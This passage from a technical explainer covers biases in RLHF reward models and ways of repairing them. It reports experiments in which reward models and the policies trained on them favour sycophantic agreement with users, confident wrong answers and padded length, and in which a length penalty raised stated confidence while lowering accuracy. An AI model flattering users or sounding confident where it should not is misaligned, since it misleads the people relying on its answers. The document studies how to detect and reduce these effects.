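| Dialect prejudice | Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B before and after preference training | Little change; masking not shown |
| Different treatment of dialects and stated identities | Released models only | Residual bias; masking inferred at most |
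| Belief bias and certainty effect | T5 before and after instruction tuning | Amplification |
| Belief bias and certainty effect | OLMo before and after instruction tuning | Amplification of one score; two moved in the opposite direction |
| Anchoring | Released models with different amounts of reasoning | Residual bias; no reliable reduction from longer reasoning |
| Poorly calibrated probabilities | GPT-4 before and after all post-training | Amplification |
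| Overconfident wording | Models before and after feedback training | Amplification |

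## Repairing a known bias without creating another

A developer who finds a bias can correct the reward and retrain the model. Even if the developer identified the bias correctly, the new model may be worse because features such as length, confidence and accuracy are often related.

Suppose a reward model gives an answer 0.6 points for being correct, 0.5 for being long and 0.7 for sounding confident. The starting model gives two answers to a question equally often.

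| Answer | Original reward | Reward without the length term |
|---|---|---|
| Long, hedged and correct | 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1 | 0.6 |
| Short, confident and wrong | 0.7 | 0.7 |

In the original reward, the preference for length happened to offset the preference for confidence, so removing the length term gives the wrong answer the higher reward. At β = 3, idealised training would produce the correct answer 77% of the time with the original reward and 43% of the time with the corrected one. A test that compared answers differing only in length would still show no remaining length bias.

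A smaller correction would have been safe, because the correct answer stays ahead as long as length is worth more than 0.1. Removing the confidence term as well would give the correct answer a lead of 0.6, but the developer would have to know the term existed.

### Subtracting a penalty

The most direct repair subtracts points in proportion to the unwanted feature. For length, the formula could be

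corrected reward = reward − λ × (number of tokens / 100)

With λ = 4, the length penalty subtracts 4 points from an answer's score for every 100 extra tokens. The penalty for agreeing with false beliefs works in a similar way. Developers can add such a penalty without retraining the reward model, but a length penalty lowers the score for necessary explanation as much as for padding.

A developer can also estimate the correction from data. Zeyu Huang and colleagues fitted a curve to the lengths and rewards of many answers, then subtracted it from the rewards. Lamparth and colleagues retested this calibration on five reward models, using best-of-N selection. On AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions, the average size of the correlation between length and reward fell from 0.316 to 0.037 when they pooled the answers to all prompts.

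However, the four newer reward models now favoured shorter answers when comparing answers to the same prompt. For three of them, the correlation between length and score was further from zero than before the correction. On the school mathematics problems in GSM8K, all five models ended up favouring longer answers, and the four newer ones did so more strongly than before.

Suppose one question has answers of 100 and 200 tokens, each worth 1 point, and a harder question has answers of 500 and 600 tokens, each worth 5. Length doesn't affect the reward within either question, but across all four answers the reward rises by about 0.9 points per 100 tokens. Subtracting that trend makes the longer answer to each question score about 0.9 points lower than the shorter one. Best-of-N selection compares answers to the same prompt, so this new bias would make it pick the shorter one, even though the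 pooled correlation between length and reward had almost disappeared.

The effect on quality was mixed. Length-adjusted AlpacaEval win rates fell below the original level for two reward models and improved for two others. Accuracy on GSM8K fell by 3.6 points for one reward model.

### Adding contrasting examples

Developers can also retrain the reward model on examples in which the feature deserves no credit. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tried this for length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. They first built pairs of answers that differed mainly in one of these features, using the double-rewriting method of Reber and colleagues. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs, and the researchers compared the majority's choices with those of four reward models.

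The reward models disagreed with people on 39.4% of the pairs. People slightly disliked the exaggerated features, whose presence had an average correlation of −0.12 with their choices, while the reward models clearly favoured them, with an average correlation of +0.36. AI judges had similar problems. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet chose the more sycophantic answer about 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people.

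Part of the preference probably came from the reward models' training data. In a sample of 2,500 pairs from that data, raters chose the answer with a list 65.5% of the time when the other answer had none. For jargon, the figure was only 54.4%, yet the reward models favoured jargon much more than people did in the test pairs. Training can therefore turn a slight imbalance in the labels into a strong preference.

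To correct this, Bharadwaj and colleagues created new training pairs in three steps:

1. They selected pairs in which neither answer showed the feature.
2. GPT-4o rewrote the rejected answer to add the feature.
3. They labelled the original preferred answer as better than the rewritten one.

They then fine-tuned the reward models on these pairs and some ordinary Chatbot Arena comparisons. Average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, though the results differed by feature. Scores on RewardBench hardly changed.

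| Feature | Change in disagreement with people |
|---|---|
| Vagueness | −22.8 points |
| Jargon | −17.1 points |
| Length | −3.4 points |
| Sycophancy | +3.8 points |
| List formatting | +4.7 points |

Bharadwaj and colleagues attribute the two increases to overcorrection. Before the repair, the reward models favoured sycophantic answers less often than people did and favoured lists about as often. Training them to penalise these features moved them away from people's preferences. With 100 pairs per feature, changes of 4 or 5 points could also be partly due to chance.

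The new pairs make overcorrection likely because the answer with the feature is always the worse one. A reward model can therefore learn that the feature is bad instead of learning to ignore it. A developer could add an equal number of pairs in which the answer with the feature is the better one. In the running example, some pairs would need to show an agreeing reply winning because the user is right.

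Contrasting examples can also depend on assumptions about what makes an answer good. Lamparth and colleagues describe a method by Tianqi Liu and colleagues that pairs each prompt with answers written for other prompts and labels these off-topic answers as worse. This teaches the reward model not to reward a polished answer to the wrong question. The method's mathematical guarantee holds only if off-topic answers are always worse and the assumed causes of raters' choices are correct.

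Bharadwaj and colleagues tested the repaired reward models but did not use them to train a language model. Their results show that the reward models' choices came closer to people's on average, but not that a language model trained on the new rewards would give better answers.

### Making the reward independent of a feature

If length is irrelevant, changing only an answer's length should not change its reward. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) call this property counterfactual invariance in *Beyond Reward Hacking*. Testing it directly requires two versions of each answer that differ only in length, which are hard to produce.

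Their method, causal reward training, uses a weaker condition that needs no rewritten answers. If a reward ignores length, and length does not affect the parts of an answer on which the reward depends, then short and long answers should receive similar ranges of rewards. They sort the training answers into groups, or bins, by the feature and add a penalty when the bins' rewards differ:

loss = ordinary preference loss + λ × Σ difference between the reward distributions of two bins

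The sum covers every pair of bins. The method measures each difference with maximum mean discrepancy, which compares the averages of many functions of the rewards instead of just the average reward. It can therefore distinguish two bins whose rewards have the same average but different spreads.

Matching the distributions of rewards for long and short answers does not guarantee that the reward is independent of length. Suppose a reward rises with length on factual questions and falls with length on creative ones. Long and short answers could have the same overall distribution of rewards, even though length affects the reward for every answer. Matching can also remove deserved differences. If long answers in the training data are better on average, forcing both groups to have the same distribution of rewards penalises quality.

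Wang and colleagues therefore tried two versions. The unconditional version compares all answers in the bins. The conditional version compares preferred answers with each other and rejected answers with each other, so long answers can keep a higher average reward if raters preferred them more often.

In the sycophancy test, 80% of training pairs had "Yes, you are right." added to the preferred answer, and the other 20% had it added to the rejected answer. Llama 3 8B was then trained with PPO and gave 50 answers to each test prompt. The table shows the share of prompts for which all 50 answers contained the phrase.

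| Reward training | Phrase in all 50 answers |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.7% |
| Unconditional | 62.6% |
| Conditional | 19.8% |

This measure may overstate the improvement. If each answer had an independent 97% chance of containing the phrase, all 50 answers would contain it for only about 22% of prompts. The phrase could therefore still have been very common in the conditional model's answers. The user's suggestion was also correct in every prompt, so the experiment tested whether training could weaken a habitual phrase, not whether the model agreed with false beliefs.

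In other experiments, reducing a bias sometimes lowered accuracy. Wang and colleagues trained models to classify reviews as positive or negative on data in which every positive review mentioned a particular concept. On Yelp reviews, the conditional version nearly removed the resulting bias for "price" and raised accuracy on reviews mentioning it from 71% to 99%. On IMDB film reviews, it also reduced the bias, but average accuracy on reviews that mentioned the chosen concept fell from 74% to 58%. The unconditional version raised accuracy to 88% but left more of the bias. A classifier that guessed at random would have no bias and 50% accuracy, so a lower bias score alone can reflect a less capable model.

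The fourth test covered decisions such as who should have priority for a kidney transplant. A coefficient measured how strongly each demographic attribute affected the decision, with zero meaning no effect. These are the results for prompts that only implied the attribute.

| Training | Gender | Race | Age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction tuning only | 0.227 | 0.251 | 0.523 |
| Ordinary feedback training | 0.181 | 0.230 | 0.261 |
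| Conditional version | 0.264 | 0.181 | 0.060 |
| Unconditional version | 0.070 | 0.213 | 0.036 |

Ordinary feedback training reduced all three coefficients. The conditional version reduced race and age bias further but raised gender bias above its level before feedback training. Averaging the three attributes would hide that increase, because the average fell from 0.224 with ordinary feedback training to 0.158 with the conditional version.

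### Removing a direction from the activations

Contrasting examples and causal training both require retraining the reward model. Fein and colleagues instead edit the activations of a trained reward model. They start with pairs of texts that differ in the unwanted feature. For hedging, one answer begins "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" and the other states the same answer directly.

The reward model reads both kinds of text, and the researchers average its final-layer activations for each kind. The difference between the two averages is a direction associated with hedging. They scale it to a length of one, call it p, and change the activations h of every later answer to

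h − α × (p · h) × p

The term p · h measures how far the activations extend along that direction. If p · h is 3, α = 1 changes it to 0, α = 0.5 to 1.5, and α = 1.5 to −1.5. The reward model then calculates its score from the edited activations.

Fein and colleagues tested five reward models. Three were Skywork V2 models built on Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Qwen3 0.6B. The other two were an Allen AI model built on Llama 3.1 8B and an older, smaller model built on DeBERTa.

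**Hedging.** Before the repair, the reward models' accuracy fell by 22.6% on average when the correct answer expressed uncertainty, and all five scored a confident wrong answer higher than the same answer with hedging. Removing the hedging direction reduced both problems without simply making the models favour hedging. They still scored the direct version higher when they could identify the correct answer, and they scored the hedged version higher when they chose wrongly.

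The strength of the repair, α, mattered more when the researchers added "confidence: low", "medium" or "high" to answers and removed the directions for all three labels. They measured whether the reward model favoured higher stated confidence on questions it could answer correctly. For the Skywork model based on Qwen3 8B, this correlation rose from 0.18 to 0.39 at α = 1, then fell to 0.01 at α = 1.5. For the Allen AI model, it rose from 0.27 to 0.33 at α = 0.5 but fell to 0.10 at α = 1. The removed directions contained useful information about confidence as well as bias, so α = 1 improved the Skywork model but harmed the Allen AI model.

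Fein and colleagues tested how answer length affects reward models' choices. They gave each model a wrong answer and a correct answer to a GSM8K problem, then replaced the correct answer with a longer version, raising the average length of the correct answers from 171 to 477 words. The DeBERTa model chose the correct answer more often when it was longer. Several newer models chose it less often, so a short wrong answer could beat a long correct one. The developers of these newer models had curated the training data to remove a preference for long answers, and Fein and colleagues conclude that such efforts can produce the opposite bias.

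Removing the length direction reduced the gap in both cases. This repair was based on mathematics problems. On a broader benchmark, RewardBench 2, it lowered the correlation between length and reward from 0.61 to 0.07 for the DeBERTa model but raised it from 0.27 to 0.31 for the Skywork Llama model. The Skywork model penalised length in the mathematics test but gave longer answers higher rewards on RewardBench 2, where they may have been better, so whether it had overcorrected depended on the test.

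To study sycophancy, the researchers used only questions that a reward model answered correctly when the user offered no opinion, then added a correct or incorrect suggestion from the user.

| Reward model | Agreed with a wrong suggestion | Agreed with a correct suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork, Qwen3 8B | 24% | 96% |
| Skywork, Llama 3.1 8B | 31% | 89% |
| Skywork, Qwen3 0.6B | 43% | 84% |
| Allen AI, Llama 3.1 8B | 58% | 99.6% |
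| DeBERTa | 63% | 60% |

The newer models did better than the DeBERTa model, but all five were still sycophantic. Removing an agreement direction could not reduce agreement with wrong suggestions without also reducing agreement with correct ones or causing other problems. This makes sense if the direction mainly represents whether the answer matches the user's suggestion, because an answer can match a suggestion that is right or wrong. To distinguish the two cases, the reward model also needs to use its information about whether the answer is correct.

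The DeBERTa model had answered all of these questions correctly without a suggestion, yet it rejected the right answer 40% of the time when the user suggested it. Some of its errors may therefore come from confusion caused by the longer prompt, and correcting for sycophancy would not fix those errors.

Removing the length, hedging and position directions had little effect on general performance. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 was 70.1% before the repairs and between 69.3% and 70.1% afterwards. Fein and colleagues tested whether they could rule out a loss of 5 points, a generous margin for a model already near the top of the rankings. With only the length direction removed, best-of-64 selection gave slightly higher accuracy on GSM8K (62.8%, up from 62.1%) and higher win rates on AlpacaEval for four of the five reward models. For AlpacaEval, they built a new length direction from similar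 prompts instead of reusing the one from mathematics.

### When a correction counts as a success

These repairs change different parts of the process, but they all try to make the reward depend less on one feature. Lamparth and colleagues describe that dependence with a regression over a fixed set of answers:

reward = g₁ × feature 1 + g₂ × feature 2 + … + remainder

The numbers g₁, g₂ and so on are the reward's linear reliance on each feature. The regression chooses them to make the average squared remainder as small as possible. In the opening example, the reliance on correctness, length and confidence is 0.6, 0.5 and 0.7. The standard correction, called a projection, subtracts the unwanted term:

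corrected reward = reward − gᵢ × feature i

On the answers used for the regression, this correction provably reduces reliance on feature i to exactly zero and leaves reliance on the other features unchanged. Because the method guarantees zero reliance on feature i for these answers, testing the corrected reward on them provides no evidence about how the repair affects training.

Lamparth and colleagues judge a correction by comparing a policy trained on the original reward with one trained on the corrected reward. They measure how much true quality changes and how much the correction shifts irrelevant features it did not target.

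| True quality | No other irrelevant feature changes | Another irrelevant feature changes |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Success | Contaminated success |
| Stays the same | No effect | Neutral displacement |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful displacement |

The right-hand column includes any increase or decrease in the average of another irrelevant feature. A length correction that also reduced flattery would count as contaminated, although a developer might welcome that reduction. The developer therefore still has to investigate the changes the test finds and decide which are harmful.

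Overcorrection has two possible causes. The penalty may be too large, in which case a smaller one would fix the problem. Or the penalized feature may contain useful information, as length does when a question needs a detailed answer, and then even a partial correction can lower quality. Trying several penalty strengths helps distinguish these cases.

The effect of a correction can also depend on the answers used to estimate it. Lamparth and colleagues cite a study by Findeis and colleagues, who tested a rule that selects neutral answers over informative ones. Where it applied, the rule predicted 58.0% of people's choices in one dataset but only 40.8% in another. A correction based on the first dataset could therefore reduce a preference that the second group of raters does not have.

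### Why a fixed test set cannot show which outcome occurred

Optimisation moves features together if they tend to occur together in the starting model's answers. Lamparth and colleagues' proof uses a simple mathematical model in which features follow a normal distribution and the reward is a weighted sum of them. After idealised training, removing a weight w from feature i changes the average of feature j by

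−β × w × Cov(feature i, feature j)

The covariance describes the starting model's answers. If longer answers are usually less confident, the covariance is negative, so removing a reward for length raises confidence. With a covariance of −0.1, a length weight of 0.5 and β = 2, average confidence rises by 0.1.

The proof uses three features, which can be called length, confidence and quality. The reward gives each a weight of one, but only quality matters to the user. The correction removes length from the reward. The proof then applies the original and corrected rewards to each of four starting models, shown here at β = 1.

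| Covariance of length and confidence | Covariance of length and quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | Contaminated success |
| 0.5 | Slightly above 0 | −0.5 | Slightly below 0 | Harmful displacement |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

If the developer tests the reward on a fixed set of answers, any score calculated from the test will be the same in all four cases. Only the starting model differs between the cases, so the answers, their features, their true quality and both sets of rewards are identical. No improvement to the scoring method can therefore separate the four outcomes, even if an infallible judge supplies the true quality of every answer.

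Confidence falls in the two cases where it changes. If the covariance between length and confidence were −0.5 instead, confidence would rise by 0.5 and the argument would still work.

A correction can also change the size of the rewards. If it halves every reward, the ranking of the answers stays the same, so ranking accuracy doesn't change. But halving the rewards has the same effect on training as halving β. A repaired model may therefore show less bias simply because the new reward trained it less strongly, in which case any useful behaviour the reward encouraged would be weaker too.

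A developer can distinguish the outcomes by measuring true quality and every relevant feature in answers from both trained policies. Lamparth and colleagues prove that these measurements are sufficient, though this is nearly true by definition, since the outcomes are classified by the same measurements. In practice, true quality is harder to measure than the features, especially for advice and essays.

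### The length-penalty experiment

Lamparth and colleagues tested displacement by training Llama 3.2 3B Instruct with GRPO. The rewards came from the Skywork model based on Llama 3.1 8B, one of the five that Fein and colleagues examined. The prompts came from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. Lamparth and colleagues ran four random seeds at each of three length penalties, λ = 0, 4 and 8. All 12 runs lasted 600 steps at β = 50, a KL penalty of 0.02.

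| Measure | No length penalty | Strongest length penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average answer length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Ability of confidence to identify correct answers | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA | 56% | 41% |
| Accuracy on MMLU | Unchanged | Unchanged |

The third row gives the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 would mean that confidence was uninformative. The model became less accurate but more confident, and its confidence became a poorer guide to which answers were right.

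The runs without a length penalty stayed at the starting model's level on confidence and TriviaQA, so the penalty almost certainly caused the changes. The evidence that it redirected training towards confidence is weaker. Stated confidence rose by only 4 points, while accuracy fell by 15. Pressure to write shorter answers might have caused some of that loss directly, without training favouring confidence any more than before. Rewarding confidence and length separately, with several weights for each, would help to distinguish these explanations.

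Only the open-ended test revealed the loss of accuracy. MMLU supplies the possible answers, whereas TriviaQA asks the model to produce one.

The penalty did not significantly change how often the model gave way to users. This is reassuring because Lamparth and colleagues had separate evidence linking length to endorsement. They studied 14,375 replies from eight models to Reddit posts where readers had judged the writer to be at fault. After adjusting for model and prompt, replies that endorsed the writer were about 125 characters shorter than the others. A length penalty could therefore favour endorsement, though the correlation does not guarantee that it will.

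### How widely the finding applies

The theorem proves that a fixed test can miss displacement, but not that most repairs cause it. It also assumes that the starting model's answers differ from those in the test set. If the test answers come from the starting model and the developer knows β, the developer can estimate the trained policies' behaviour by giving each answer a weight of e^(βr). Comparing the estimates under the original and corrected rewards would reveal any predicted change in confidence or quality.

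Reweighting works poorly when training is strong. At an optimisation strength of 50, an answer with a reward only 0.1 higher gets about 150 times the weight. A few test answers would then determine the result, and the trained model might tend to give answers that are not in the test set. Real training also only approximates the idealised solution.

The experiment covers one combination of language model, reward model, prompt set and training method. Because it used four seeds, one unusual run is unlikely to explain the result, but the result might not hold for a larger model or a different penalty. Related work makes displacement more plausible. For example, Zhiheng Li and colleagues found that image classifiers which relied less on one misleading cue relied more on others, but this does not establish how often displacement happens in feedback training.

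Published repairs provide little further evidence because few researchers have looked for side effects. Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30:

- Five lowered true quality in at least one setting. For two of these, the evidence came from Lamparth and colleagues' own tests. One was the method of Fein and colleagues, which still improved quality with four of five reward models.
- Twelve reported better quality in a policy's answers, but did not report enough about other features to rule out displacement.
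- The remaining 13 did not measure the change in quality in a policy's answers.

None of the 30 measured how much confidence the policy's answers expressed, although a length penalty could plausibly affect it by discouraging hedging. The 25 repairs without a reported loss of quality may still have worked as intended.

Benchmark scores for reward models are a poor substitute for these measurements. Lamparth and colleagues cite a comparison by Ivison and colleagues in which the reward model with the highest RewardBench score produced the weakest policy after PPO. The small changes in RewardBench scores reported for contrasting examples and direction removal are therefore a useful check on the reward models, but they do not establish that training a policy with those models is safe.

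### A checklist for accepting a repair

Most of these checks follow Lamparth and colleagues' recommendations, with additions from the other experiments. A developer can use best-of-N selection as a first check that takes little compute, then train policies if the results look promising.

1. **Confirm that the bias exists in this reward model.** Compare its preferences with people's or with known answers. A standard correction for length could make a reward model worse if it already penalises long answers.
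2. **List what must not get worse.** Include length, stated confidence and sycophancy, along with any other feature that often occurs with the target in the starting model's answers. Set the largest acceptable loss for each before training.
3. **Train a comparison model.** Use the same starting model, prompts and optimisation strength with the original reward and with the corrected one. Repeat both with several random seeds.
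4. **Test new answers from both policies.** Include open-ended questions with known answers as well as multiple-choice ones.
5. **Include cases where the feature is appropriate.** A repaired model should still give a long answer when the question needs one, sound confident when the evidence is strong and agree with a user who is right.
6. **Try weaker corrections.** If quality falls only at high strengths, reduce the correction. If it falls even with a small one, the feature probably contains useful information.
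7. **Compare the spread of rewards before and after the repair.** If the correction has shrunk them, adjust β and test again, so that weaker training does not look like less bias.
8. **Repeat the test with a starting model from another family.** Estimate the correction from a second set of answers too, preferably with different raters.
9. **Accept the repair only for the conditions tested.** If the target bias falls, quality holds up and no listed feature gets worse by more than the agreed limit, the developer can rule out a large displacement among those features. An error missing from the list could still have grown.
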